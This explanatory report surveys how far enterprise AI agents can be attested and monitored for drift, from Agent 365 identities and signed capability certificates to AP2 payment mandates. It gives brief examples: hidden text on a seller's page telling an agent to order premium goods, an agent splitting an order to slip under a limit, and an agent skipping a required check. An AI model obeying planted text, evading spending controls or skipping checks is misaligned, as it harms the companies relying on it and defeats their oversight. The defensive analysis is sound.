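# How mature are the tools for attesting the objectives of enterprise AI agents and detecting drift?

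## What it means to attest an objective and to detect drift

An enterprise AI agent is software that uses a large language model to plan and carry out a task over several steps. It has access to company data and to tools that can change things such as a customer database or a payment account. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and automate office routines. Many want proof of each agent's purpose and limits that an auditor or a trading partner can check. They also want a warning when an agent's behaviour departs from that purpose. The proof is usually called attestation, and the departure is called drift.

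Attestation uses cryptography to check whether a file is the same one that someone approved. Drift detection compares an agent's observed behavior with some reference. Much of the difficulty is that a company can approve every file in an agent and still not know how the agent will behave.

### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components of an agent: the model, its instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls, and logging. The parts that matter most for attestation and drift are the model, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory, and the people who own the agent.

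This section and those that follow use the example of a company's purchasing agent, which buys office supplies from approved sellers. The agent may spend up to $500 an order and $2,000 a month, and it must escalate everything else to a person.

The company rents the agent's model from a provider over the internet. The system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any request, states the agent's purpose and limits. The tools are a catalogue search and a function that places orders. The permissions determine which sellers' accounts the agent can use and what it can charge to the company card. The memory holds facts that staff have entered, such as which toner fits which printer. The owners are a procurement manager who set the limits and an engineering team that maintains the prompt and the tools. The provider is less directly involved, but it controls the model, which neither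 owner can inspect. IMDA advises companies to tie every agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, so that somebody is accountable for it.

IMDA recommends hard limits over written instructions wherever possible. For example, a company should remove a tool from an agent's reach instead of telling the agent not to use it. The purchasing agent's card can refuse an order of $501, but it can't refuse one because the goods are not office supplies, since the same approved seller may stock both staplers and garden furniture. Access controls can therefore enforce some of the agent's purpose, such as its spending limit, but the rest requires judgement.

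### Declared and pursued objectives

The declared objective is the written statement of what an agent is for, what it may do and what it must not do. Companies rarely keep it in one document. The Microsoft paper *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to company policy, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, and notes that these sources can conflict. The pursued objective is what the agent's behaviour actually works towards.

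A manager can sign an agent's declared objective because it is a text, and anyone can later confirm that the text is unchanged and that the manager signed it. There is nothing comparable to sign for the objective the agent actually pursues. A model's weights are a file, but nobody can read that file and find an aim in it. The same weights can also produce different outputs from the same input.

Suppose a seller's product page contains hidden text that tells any AI reading it to order the premium version. This is called prompt injection, in which the model mistakes planted text for an instruction. If the purchasing agent complies, its system prompt is still the approved one, and its credentials and all signatures are still valid. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls the assumption that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness a "category error".

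Reading the agent's code does not reliably establish its objective either. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, considers an agent whose manifest (its formal declaration of what it will do) lists data analysis but whose code scans the network. Predicting the behaviour of arbitrary code is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. The design therefore confines high-risk agents to a restricted programming language and requires human confirmation or policy approval for actions with outside effects. These measures make an undeclared aim hard to carry out but do not identify it.

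Models' accounts of their own goals may be unfaithful, so Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, chose not to ask for them. They instead adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a complex system as if it had goals because doing so yields useful predictions. They made no claim about what went on inside the model. They tested models in a simulated investment fund where two goals, higher profits and lower carbon emissions, required buying different shares.

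That choice of setting was essential, because behaviour reveals an objective only where rival objectives would lead to different actions. A purchasing agent that aims to keep the office stocked and one that aims to use up its $2,000 every month will place much the same orders in a busy month. An observer can tell them apart only in a quiet month, when the cupboards are full. More observation can raise confidence in an inferred objective, but it can't prove it.

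Attestation does help with the inference. Last week's test results apply to today's agent only if the model, prompt and tools are the same, and a signature can establish that they are.

### How attestation works

The standard vocabulary for attestation comes from *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, usually by comparing it with reference values supplied in advance. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision.

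Suppose a seller will trade with the purchasing agent only if the agent runs with the approved prompt. The server that hosts the agent is the attester, an outside checking service is the verifier, the seller is the relying party, and the procurement team supplies the reference value. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways the result can reach the seller. In the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier and presents it to the seller, as a traveller presents a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the server gives its raw evidence to the seller, who forwards it to the verifier, as an employer contacts a university about an applicant's degree.

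Attestation relies on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. A hash of the loaded code or files is called a measurement when it serves as evidence. The verifier can confirm that the agent has the approved prompt by comparing two hashes, without seeing the prompt. However, deleting a stray comma and changing $500 to $5,000 both cause a mismatch, and the verifier cannot tell from the hashes which change was made.

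A signer creates a digital signature with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from that signer and hasn't been altered since, but not that its contents are true. The seller keeps the verifier's public key on file to make this check.

So the chain always depends on trusting someone, such as the hardware maker who vouches that a device measures correctly, or whoever supplied the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles. If the company that runs the agent also runs the verifier and chooses the reference values, the seller has little more than the company's signed assurance. Evidence also goes out of date. A common remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number that the attester must include in its signed reply, so that it cannot pass off last month's report as today's.

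*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), an individual draft from Huawei that was due to expire on 27 August 2026, proposes a list of claims for such evidence. They include a hash of the model's weights, a hash of the policy on inputs, the owner's identity, the agent's capabilities and the interfaces it may call. Prompts and tools appear only as possible later additions. When a company reaches a model through a cloud service and the weights are secret, the draft instead uses a model identifier that the provider endorses. For the purchasing agent, the claims would cover the sellers' interfaces but not the prompt that states the spending limits, and they would rely on the provider to identify the model.

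Other researchers want attestation to cover more than the identity of code. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues for "capability attestation" on the grounds that a company needs to verify an agent's authority, tools and data access as well as the hardware it runs on. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for supercomputing clusters that attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This brings signed evidence much closer to behaviour, but an observer still has to infer the agent's aim from its actions.

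### Three kinds of drift

Configuration drift is a change in the agent's model, prompt, tools, permissions or memory. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a monitor that compares the agent's model, its tools and a SHA-256 hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the agent from running if any of them differ. The monitor checks only once, when a request first enters the system, and it produces no signed report that an outsider could examine.

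Behavioural drift is a change over time in what the agent does, whether or not anyone has changed one of its parts. Goal drift is behaviour that departs from the declared objective. The three often occur together, but each can occur alone, as the purchasing agent example shows.

- Configuration drift alone: an engineer rewrites "do not exceed $500" as "spend at most $500". The hash of the prompt changes and the orders stay the same.
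- Behavioural drift alone: one approved seller raises its paper prices, and the agent moves its orders to another approved seller. Its parts are unchanged and every order is within the rules.
- Goal drift alone: from its first day the agent buys a $60 birthday cake each month from an approved seller. Cake is not an office supply, so each purchase should have gone to a person. No part has changed, and month six looks exactly like month one.

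The cakes stay under the spending limits and involve no attack, so they fit Copty and colleagues' warning that an action can respect every permission and still violate an agent's purpose. Detection would be even harder if the company had used the first month as its baseline, the record of accepted behaviour against which it compares later behaviour, because the cakes would then count as normal.

Researchers disagree on whether goal drift requires a change in behavior. Arike and colleagues define it as deviation from the original objective over time, and they score it against a baseline run. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. An agent that was equally off target in both runs would score zero. Copty and colleagues compare each action with the agent's stated purpose, so even an agent's first action outside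 that purpose counts as drift. This wider definition suits a company better, because a purchase that breaks the rules is just as much of a problem if the agent has been making such purchases since launch.

If an agent writes to its own memory after each task, its configuration changes by design, and a hash over the whole memory will soon stop matching its original value. A checker has to leave memory out or set separate rules for what may enter it.

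Mirza's *Agentic drift*, an undated IBM article, gives an example in which all three kinds occur together. An agent plans fibre-optic routes and must confirm that two paths are physically separate. After a model update, it starts skipping that check to answer faster. The model has changed, the behaviour has changed, and the new behaviour breaks a requirement. Mirza calls all of this "agentic drift", which is convenient shorthand but obscures which change a given tool would detect.

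"Intent drift" is an even less reliable label. Copty and colleagues use it for behaviour that violates an agent's purpose, while *AgenticOS* uses it for a mismatch between an agent's manifest and its actual objective. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) concerns users who revise their request mid-conversation, and the risk that the agent keeps following the old one. In an opinion piece for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, Dhivya Balasubramanian uses the term for a security control that has outlived the threat it was built for. A buyer who sees the phrase in a product description should ask what has drifted and what it has drifted from.

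### Four questions and a maturity scale

The same four questions apply to each tool in the following sections:

1. What does it prove or measure?
2. Against what reference?
3. Who can check the result?
4. How far is it in use, and who has tested it independently?

The answer to the second question largely determines which drift a tool can find. A tool can find configuration drift with a list of approved parts and behavioural drift with a baseline of past behaviour, but it needs the declared objective to find goal drift of the birthday-cake kind. The third question separates attestation from ordinary record-keeping. A seller can check a signed result with a public key, but must already trust the company to believe its internal dashboard.

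For the fourth question a plain scale helps. It is this reference's own and has no official standing.

| Mark | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Research prototype | Researchers have built it and described how it works, but no vendor offers it |
| Preview | A vendor offers it for trial and may still change or withdraw it |
| Generally available | A vendor or project supports it for production use |
| Independently tested | People with no stake in it have run it and published the results |
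| Standardised | A standards body has approved and published the specification |

A product can hold several of these marks at once, and a later mark does not imply the earlier ones. General availability is weak evidence that a product works. For example, IBM builds its agent-testing framework into commercial consulting products, but Mirza gives no figure for how often the framework catches a skipped step.

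Messous's text does not earn the last mark, because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months at most. *RFC 9334* has IETF consensus, but the IETF published it as an informational document, not an Internet standard. It defines roles and vocabulary but leaves data formats to other specifications, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to read each other's evidence.

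## Agent registries and identities in Microsoft Agent 365 and its rivals

Before a company can check what its agents are for, it has to know which agents it has and who is responsible for each one. An agent registry lists each agent with its owner, identity and permissions. An agent identity is an account the agent uses to sign in to other systems, much as an employee does.

Microsoft combines agent registries and identities in Agent 365. It announced the product on 18 November 2025, offered it first through Frontier, its early-access programme, and put it on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Each person who manages or sponsors agents, or has agents work on their behalf, needs a licence. If 40 employees order supplies through the purchasing agent and a manager outside that group sponsors it, the company needs 41 licences, or $615 a month. Some features, such as detecting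 risky agents, also require a licence for Entra ID P2 or the Microsoft 365 E5 suite.

In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 50 million registered agents. This is the vendor's own count, and it does not measure how complete any one company's registry is.

### Following the purchasing agent through Agent 365

How an agent gets into the registry depends on where it runs. If the engineering team built the purchasing agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, the registry lists it alongside the company's other Microsoft agents, but if the team used Amazon Bedrock, an administrator first has to connect the two systems through registry sync. Microsoft labelled registry sync a preview and warned against using it in production. It could not yet run on a schedule, so an agent created after the last sync could be missing from the list. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026)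 gave July as the date for general availability, but in November Microsoft still labelled the expanded version, which gives Entra identities to agents from Google, Salesforce, OpenAI and others, a preview.

Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find. At launch, a preview function looked for only one such agent, OpenClaw, and only on Windows. Microsoft had promised in 2025 that IT leaders could "track every agent being used, built, or brought into the organization", but the functions on sale six months later covered much less.

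Once the team submits the purchasing agent for approval, an administrator can review its data access and permissions, then publish or reject it. The resulting registry entry can include the agent's name, description, publisher, owner, permissions, tools and usage. Pozin and Baroudi (2026), in *What's New in Agent 365*, call this entry "a complete record", but note in a footnote that the fields depend on the platform the agent came from and that some agents supply only some of them. The description is the field closest to a declared objective.

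The agent also receives an Entra Agent ID, an account in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing sign-ins and access. Copilot Studio creates one for every new agent and companies cannot opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. The account has no password or key of its own. Microsoft explains that it comes from a template called a blueprint, which records the kind of agent, its publisher, the roles it may offer and the permissions it has. The blueprint also holds the credentials. When the purchasing agent needs to read the supplies budget, software uses those credentials to get a token, a short signed message, from Entra. The agent then presents the token to the budget system. If the company runs five agents from the same blueprint, an administrator can disable all five at once.

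Microsoft requires every agent identity to have at least one human sponsor when it is created, but an owner is optional. The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it, while the owner looks after its configuration. During a security incident, the sponsor may also have to decide whether the agent's behaviour was expected. The procurement manager is the natural choice for the purchasing agent, but if an engineer without an Agent ID administrator role creates the identity and names no sponsor, the engineer usually becomes the sponsor. If the engineer then leaves, the role passes to the engineer's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The company therefore always has someone to contact, but neither step requires that person to read the agent's instructions or approve its purpose.

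The agent starts with limited permissions inherited from its blueprint, and its owner or sponsor can request more. Microsoft's Conditional Access feature can block the agent from a resource if, for example, Entra rates it as high-risk. Pozin and Baroudi noted that at launch, Conditional Access and risk detection were generally available for agents that act on behalf of a user, but only in preview for agents with their own access. The purchasing agent could fall into either group, since it acts for a user when an employee asks it for toner and uses its own access when it reorders toner overnight.

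On the same day, a Microsoft table listed support for agents "operating behind the scenes" with their own access as generally available, but it did not show that two of the main protections for such agents were still in preview. Microsoft has since declared Entra Agent ID generally available, and its list of new functions includes a Conditional Access template for autonomous agents that is not marked as a preview. This suggests that the access rules have left preview, but it does not show whether risk detection has.

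Logs record the agent's sign-ins. On supported platforms, Microsoft also shows what a user asked, what the agent did, which models and tools it called and whether it succeeded. These records are for the IT, security and business staff of the company using the agent, so a seller who disputes an order would have to trust that company's copy.

The risk signals start from a baseline of the agent's normal activity. Microsoft lists six grounds for flagging an agent:

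- it tried to reach a resource that it does not usually access
- it signed in far more often than usual
- it tried and failed to reach something it had no permission for
- it signed in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky
- its activity matched a known pattern of attack
- an administrator confirmed that someone had compromised it

All six are "offline" detections, meaning that Entra makes them after the activity rather than while the agent is signing in. In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft promised access policies that respond to "real-time context and risk". A policy can block a sign-in as it happens, but it relies on an agent risk rating based on earlier activity.

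Microsoft's other security products also provide signals about agents. Purview, which protects company data, raises an alert when an agent's activity passes set thresholds, as described in Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents*. The signals from Purview and from Defender, which looks for attacks, were still in preview on 1 May, according to Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation*. A single, continuously updated rating that administrators can see across all these products reached preview only in November.

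The core of Agent 365 is generally available, but the public evidence for it comes from Microsoft and its customers. Avanade, a consultancy that Microsoft co-founded, credits the product with "significantly" reducing risk but gives no figures. The product has also changed quickly. About six weeks after launch, Microsoft withdrew support for an older way of registering agents, and its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only that way would stop working.

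### What rival products sign and who can check it

Suppose an office-supply seller wants to confirm that an order came from the purchasing agent. Entra signs the agent's token, and Microsoft explains how a receiving service can check the signature with a public-key method called RS256. Anyone with Microsoft's public key could run the same check on a copy of the token. But Microsoft issues an agent's tokens only within the tenant (one organisation's separate area of Entra) where the agent was created, and the agent cannot use them to reach services in another tenant. A software company can publish a blueprint to its customers, but each customer then creates local identities from it. The token therefore works well for identifying the purchasing agent to its own company's budget system, but poorly for identifying it to outsiders such as the seller.

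Amazon and Google run agents on their own clouds and keep their own records of them. The permissions Microsoft requests for registry sync suggest that Amazon's records include a list of each agent's versions, which could help an auditor find out when an agent changed. The same permissions let the connection run and delete agents, which is a lot of power for an inventory tool, so its key needs careful protection. In November Microsoft introduced connections that need no stored key on supported platforms.

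Okta and Ping Identity sell identity management that works across several clouds. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* gives a sample token for an expense agent. The token identifies the employee who authorised the action, the agent carrying it out and the two operations the agent may perform, and it expires after five minutes. Okta's Cross App Access is similar in that the company's identity system signs a short-lived statement that one application may act for a user in another. These tokens make delegation much clearer than a shared password does. But they only grant permission to use a system, so spending limits need a separate signed record, called a mandate.

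SPIFFE is an open standard for giving running software an identity, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. SPIRE first checks properties of the machine and the program, such as which container image (a packaged copy of the software) is running. If they match an administrator's entry, SPIRE signs a short-lived certificate or token with the program's name. Ping uses SPIRE to validate an agent before issuing its own token. SPIRE's checks can bring identity closer to attestation if the purchasing agent's prompt is packed into its container image and the entry specifies that exact image. Changing the prompt then changes the image, so SPIRE won't issue a new certificate. These checks don't detect a changed prompt if the agent fetches it from a database each morning, because the image stays the same.

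Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for communication between agents from different organisations. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address and skills, which its publisher can sign. This suits the seller better than an Entra token because the card is meant for outsiders. However, the publisher writes the card, and signing it does not prove that a description such as "buys office supplies within approved limits" is true.

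Drata, a compliance-software company, sells a product called AI Agent Governance. According to Help Net Security's *Drata brings visibility, control and auditability to enterprise AI agents*, the product finds every agent in a company, matches each one to an owner and permissions, checks every action against that agent's policy, flags drift immediately, and keeps a "tamper-evident" log. These are Drata's claims, and the announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. Tamper evidence is useful to an outsider only if someone other than the record-keeper can check the log, and the announcement does not identify anyone who can.

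| Product or standard | What is signed | Who signs | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | A token naming the agent, its tenant and its blueprint | Microsoft Entra | The signature, yes, but the token gives no access outside the tenant |
| Amazon and Google | Credentials for agents on their clouds | The cloud provider | Only services that accept that provider's credentials |
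| Okta and Ping Identity | A short-lived record of delegation | The company's identity system | Yes, after agreeing to trust that system |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | A certificate or token naming the program | The company's SPIRE server | Yes, with that server's public keys |
| A2A Agent Card | The agent's published description | Its publisher | Yes, with the publisher's public key |
| Drata | A log of decisions, by Drata's account tamper-evident | No signer named | No outside check described |

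### A new tool under a valid credential

Suppose an engineer gives the purchasing agent a tool that adds sellers to the approved list. The agent can now approve a seller and then buy from it, which removes a limit the procurement manager relied on. Its credential need not change. The agent keeps the same identifier, blueprint and sponsor, and Entra still issues valid tokens.

Agent 365 does give the company some chances to notice the new tool. An administrator can block tools, but the control that Pozin and Baroudi describe applies across the whole company, and the finance team may already have approval for this one. The registry may show the tool if the agent's platform reports it and somebody looks. Entra may flag an unfamiliar resource after the agent first uses the tool, but it could miss this if the tool runs with its maker's credentials, because the tool then acts as the engineer and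 not as the agent. Pozin and Baroudi tell security teams to search for this risky configuration. The company is better protected if the tool needs a permission that neither the engineer nor the agent has, since somebody would have to grant it.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this problem "silent capability escalation". The March 2026 preprint proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change. The issuer lists each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions, puts the list into a standard order, and computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole. The certificate contains that hash. Each time the agent asks for access, a verifier computes the hash of the current list and compares the two:

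H(current tools) = H(certified tools)

If they differ, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set. The purchasing agent's new tool would cause a mismatch on its first request. The verifier also checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent has not received more authority than whoever delegated the work to it has.

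The design also catches a tool whose code has changed under the same name and version, if the code is open to inspection. For a closed tool, the hash covers only the public description (name, version and interface). A supplier could rewrite the catalogue search to favour its own products without changing the hash. Zhou also leaves memory and user instructions out of the hash because they change constantly and would keep invalidating the certificate. The tool list doesn't include the system prompt either, so an edit from $500 to $5,000 would go undetected. The comparison also depends on an accurate list of current tools, so if the company's own server compiles that list, a seller must still trust the company.

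The certificate also names a model, but it does not prove that this model ran. Where special hardware is unavailable, Zhou proposes replaying recorded inputs through the named model and comparing the answers. If a substitute model gives mismatching answers on a share p of prompts, its chance of passing n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 50 passes, an auditor can say with 99% confidence that p is below about 9%, or 18 in every 200 orders, assuming the test prompts resemble real ones. Some models also give different answers when the same input is repeated. On a scale where 1 means identical text, Zhou measured 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, so a replay check could easily flag a substitution when an agent really is running on Kimi.

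Zhou reports that the system caught seven types of attack in chains of 5 to 20 agents, with no false positives. Basic verification took 97 microseconds. A more private version, in which an agent proves facts about its certificate without revealing its full tool list, took 13.8 milliseconds. Zhou also describes how to attach the certificate to an A2A Agent Card, which would let a seller check it. The results are promising for a research prototype, but Zhou both designed the system and chose the attacks, and nobody outside the project has repeated the tests.

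### Why a valid identity does not establish purpose

Microsoft has compared an Agent ID to a VIN, the identification number that a manufacturer stamps on each car. The comparison is good because an Agent ID can be used to find out which agent is acting and who owns it, but not what the agent is trying to do.

The purchasing agent's monthly birthday cake orders would pass every identity check, because the agent signs in at its usual rate, visits a familiar seller and stays within its permissions. Microsoft suggests that access to an unfamiliar resource can point to activity "beyond the agent's intended purpose", but Entra compares the access with the agent's past activity rather than with that purpose. It therefore treats unwanted actions that the agent repeats as normal and may flag a legitimate new task as suspicious.

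In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft promised users visibility into "task adherence", which sounds like a comparison of an agent's behavior with its declared objective. The launch list from Pozin and Baroudi includes sessions, active users and exceptions, but no measure of task adherence. Drata comes closer to such a comparison by promising to check each action against an agent's policy. This check could catch the cake order if someone had written a policy that defined office supplies and the software could tell what was in the order. Drata's announcement gives no evidence on whether the software can identify an order's contents.

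The vendors can reply that a company can limit the damage an agent does without knowing its aim. Restricted permissions keep a misdirected agent away from most systems, and a named sponsor can decide quickly whether to shut it down. Microsoft also planned a preview for June 2026 that would map each agent's devices, tools and reachable cloud resources, so that security teams could estimate its "blast radius", the harm it could do if something went wrong. After an incident, logs help those teams reconstruct what happened.

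This is a good reply, and for many companies it is reason enough to buy a registry. The purchasing agent cannot spend more than $2,000 a month, whatever it is trying to do. Permissions are less reassuring when the agent's ordinary work is sensitive, since an agent allowed to read every supplier contract can misuse any of them. Someone also has to notice a problem before they can investigate it. After six months the company would have spent $360 on cake, and the logs might well show every order, but none of these signals would have given anyone a reason to open them.

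## Signed records of user authorisation in AP2 and Verifiable Intent

A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a user has authorised an agent to do, and it can include the spending limits that identity tokens leave out. It is the closest existing thing to an attested objective, because it records some of the declared objective in a form that a seller or card company can check.

Two specifications define mandates for payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", so it treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the buyer's own agent. Ordinary program code must do all the checking, because an attacker could manipulate a language model into skipping checks.

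### Checkout and payment mandates

AP2 splits an authorisation into two mandates so that each party sees only what it needs. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the seller. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and it goes to the credential provider (the wallet or card service that holds the payment details), the payment network and the seller's payment processor.

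Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. If the procurement manager is available when the basket is ready, she can approve the items and the price and sign the closed mandates herself. An open mandate sets limits, which AP2 calls constraints. The manager signs it in advance, and the agent later signs a closed mandate that must meet those constraints.

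The purchasing agent's rules translate into AP2's fields as follows:

| The manager's rule | AP2 field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sellers only | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | The list of approved sellers |
| At most $500 an order | `payment.amount_range` | `max`: 50000, `currency`: USD |
| At most $2,000 a month | `payment.budget`, with `payment.agent_recurrence` | `max`: 2000, `frequency`: ON_DEMAND |
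| This month only | `exp` | The end of the month |
| Office supplies only | No matching field | |

`payment.budget` caps the total spent under one mandate and has no period of its own, so a monthly limit requires a new mandate every month. The units are also unclear. AP2 defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. It states no unit for `payment.budget`, where the example is 1000.00. An engineer who guesses the unit wrong could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

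### Keys, layers and selective disclosure

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a chain of three signed layers. In the first, the card provider signs a credential, valid for about a year, that contains the public key of the manager's phone and the last four digits of the card. In the second, the phone signs the agent's public key and the manager's limits, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. In the third, the agent signs the details of one purchase, which are valid for about five minutes. This layer has one part for the payment network and another for the seller, and a shared hash ties both to the same basket. When the manager approves a basket in person, the first two layers are enough.

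Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one. A thief who copies the manager's signed limits can't spend anything without the agent's private key, and the agent can't raise its own limits without the manager's key. However, the chain identifies the agent only by its key, so every signature stays valid if the agent's model or prompt changes, as with an Entra credential.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* also allows the company that provides the agent to sign the limits on the user's behalf. The seller must then trust that provider to have shown the manager the limits and obtained her consent. This is easier to set up, but the provider's signature is weaker evidence than the manager's own.

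Both specifications use selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal only part of a signed mandate. The signed list of approved sellers replaces each seller's details with a hash computed from those details and a random value. When the agent places an order, it gives the seller only that seller's details and random value. The seller computes the hash and finds it in the signed list, which confirms that it is approved without revealing the other approved sellers. The random values prevent it from identifying the others by hashing guesses at their details. The seller also doesn't see the $500 limit, which is in the payment mandate, unless it processes its own payments. Hiding the limit matters because a seller who knew it might raise its price to match.

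### A purchase with no human present

Suppose the manager wants the agent to restock the office while she is away. Under AP2, the purchase has eight steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from the manager's instructions.
2. The manager reads the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, such as a wallet app. She confirms with her fingerprint and the app signs both mandates. Each contains the agent's public key, and the payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate. The manager can now leave.
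3. The agent fills a basket at an approved seller, which returns a signed list of the items and prices.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, each with a hash of the seller's signed list.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, the amount, the payee and any other payment limits. If everything fits, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
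6. The seller receives the token and the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks that the hash matches the current basket, that its own name is on the approved list, and that the items meet any limits on goods.
7. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment.
8. The processor and the seller each sign a receipt.

If a check fails, the party that ran it returns a signed error instead. A seller that cannot evaluate a limit can also ask for the manager to come back and approve the basket in person.

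In a dispute, anyone who holds the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes and see what the manager approved and what the seller charged for. AP2 does not specify how long the parties must keep these records, how an investigator retrieves them, or who bears the loss. It also allows one company to play several or all of the roles, which weakens the evidence, as it does in other forms of attestation.

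### Four orders under one mandate

Here is how four orders from an approved seller would fare under the mandate in the table above:

| Order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $480 of paper and toner | Passes | 48000 is below the maximum of 50000 |
| $520 of paper and toner | Fails | 52000 is above the maximum, so the credential provider releases no token |
| $480 of paper and toner, after $1,600 of orders this month | Fails | The total would reach $2,080 |
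| $300 of gift cards | Passes | The order breaks no signed limit |

The agent can easily get the second order through by splitting it into two orders of $260, which will both pass if they fit within the month's budget. The third order fails only if somebody keeps a running total. A processor that works for one seller can't do this because it doesn't see orders from the others, so the credential provider or the network is better placed to do it.

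These results assume that the agent can reuse its mandates throughout the month, which AP2 leaves unclear. The `payment.agent_recurrence` field lets an agent reuse a payment mandate, but checkout mandates have no equivalent field. A general rule also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. AP2 allows but does not require credential providers and networks to reject overlapping mandates, so compliance with the rule depends partly on the agent's own software. A cautious company could have the manager sign new mandates for every order, but delegating the work would then save her little time.

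The gift cards pass because AP2 constrains payments in much more detail than goods. Its *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints, while its *Checkout Mandate* defines only two, the permitted sellers and the permitted items. The item constraint, `checkout.line_items`, would stop the gift cards, but it requires the manager to list each acceptable product by its identifier and fix the quantity. The basket must match the list exactly, so if the manager approves three boxes of paper and the agent orders two, the order fails. This suits a one-off shopping list, but not a standing instruction to keep supplies stocked.

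Writing "office supplies" in a description would not help either, because Mastercard treats product names, brands, colours and sizes only as "informational context". It treats amounts, payees and merchants as limits that software can enforce.

AP2 permits new constraint types, so the company could define its own field for classes of goods. Any party that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This rule is safe, but every seller who hasn't adopted the new field would reject the agent's orders, including those for paper. The sellers would also have to agree on what counts as an office supply.

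### What a mandate proves

A mandate proves that a user, or a provider acting for the user, authorised purchases within set limits. Other parties can check a transaction against those limits. Unlike a risk signal built from past activity, this check needs no baseline, so it works on the agent's first order. It also limits the damage from prompt injection. Hidden text on a product page may still persuade the agent to buy the premium version, but it can't make the agent pay more than the mandate allows.

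The mandate does not show why the agent acted. The signed records would look the same whether the agent bought the gift cards because the manager asked for staff prizes, because it misread a request for greeting cards, or because a seller's page contained planted instructions.

When Mastercard launched Verifiable Intent, its chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), asked in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". The specification has a narrower use, which is to check whether the agent stayed within the limits that the user signed. Its name suggests more than its technical description, which refers only to evidence that actions were "within the scope delegated by a human user".

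A mandate also can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote down, and the agent writes the first draft. If the manager says "restock the office, but nothing extravagant", a language model has to turn that into fields and numbers. The manager sees the result before she signs, but she may be more likely to notice a wrong number than a missing rule. Mastercard describes turning delegated intent into enforceable constraints as "the decisive challenge". According to an Internet-Draft on intent security, hosted by the IETF, constraints can also degrade as they pass between agents or tools.

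Limits that were right when the manager signed them can also be wrong by the time the agent acts. Another draft hosted by the IETF proposes adding `environment.*` constraints to Verifiable Intent, which would require an agent to prove, for example, that its source of funds still meets the original conditions. A company that froze its supplies budget mid-month would want such a check.

### The FIDO Alliance and the state of the standard

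In April 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a payments working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop both. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is handing over ownership of AP2, which should make its competitors more willing to adopt it.

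Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two specifications as complementary, with AP2 standardising how parties define and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent standardising how they prove it. But AP2 also specifies signatures, key binding and selective disclosure, so the two overlap more than his description suggests. Part of FIDO's work will be to merge them or separate them cleanly.

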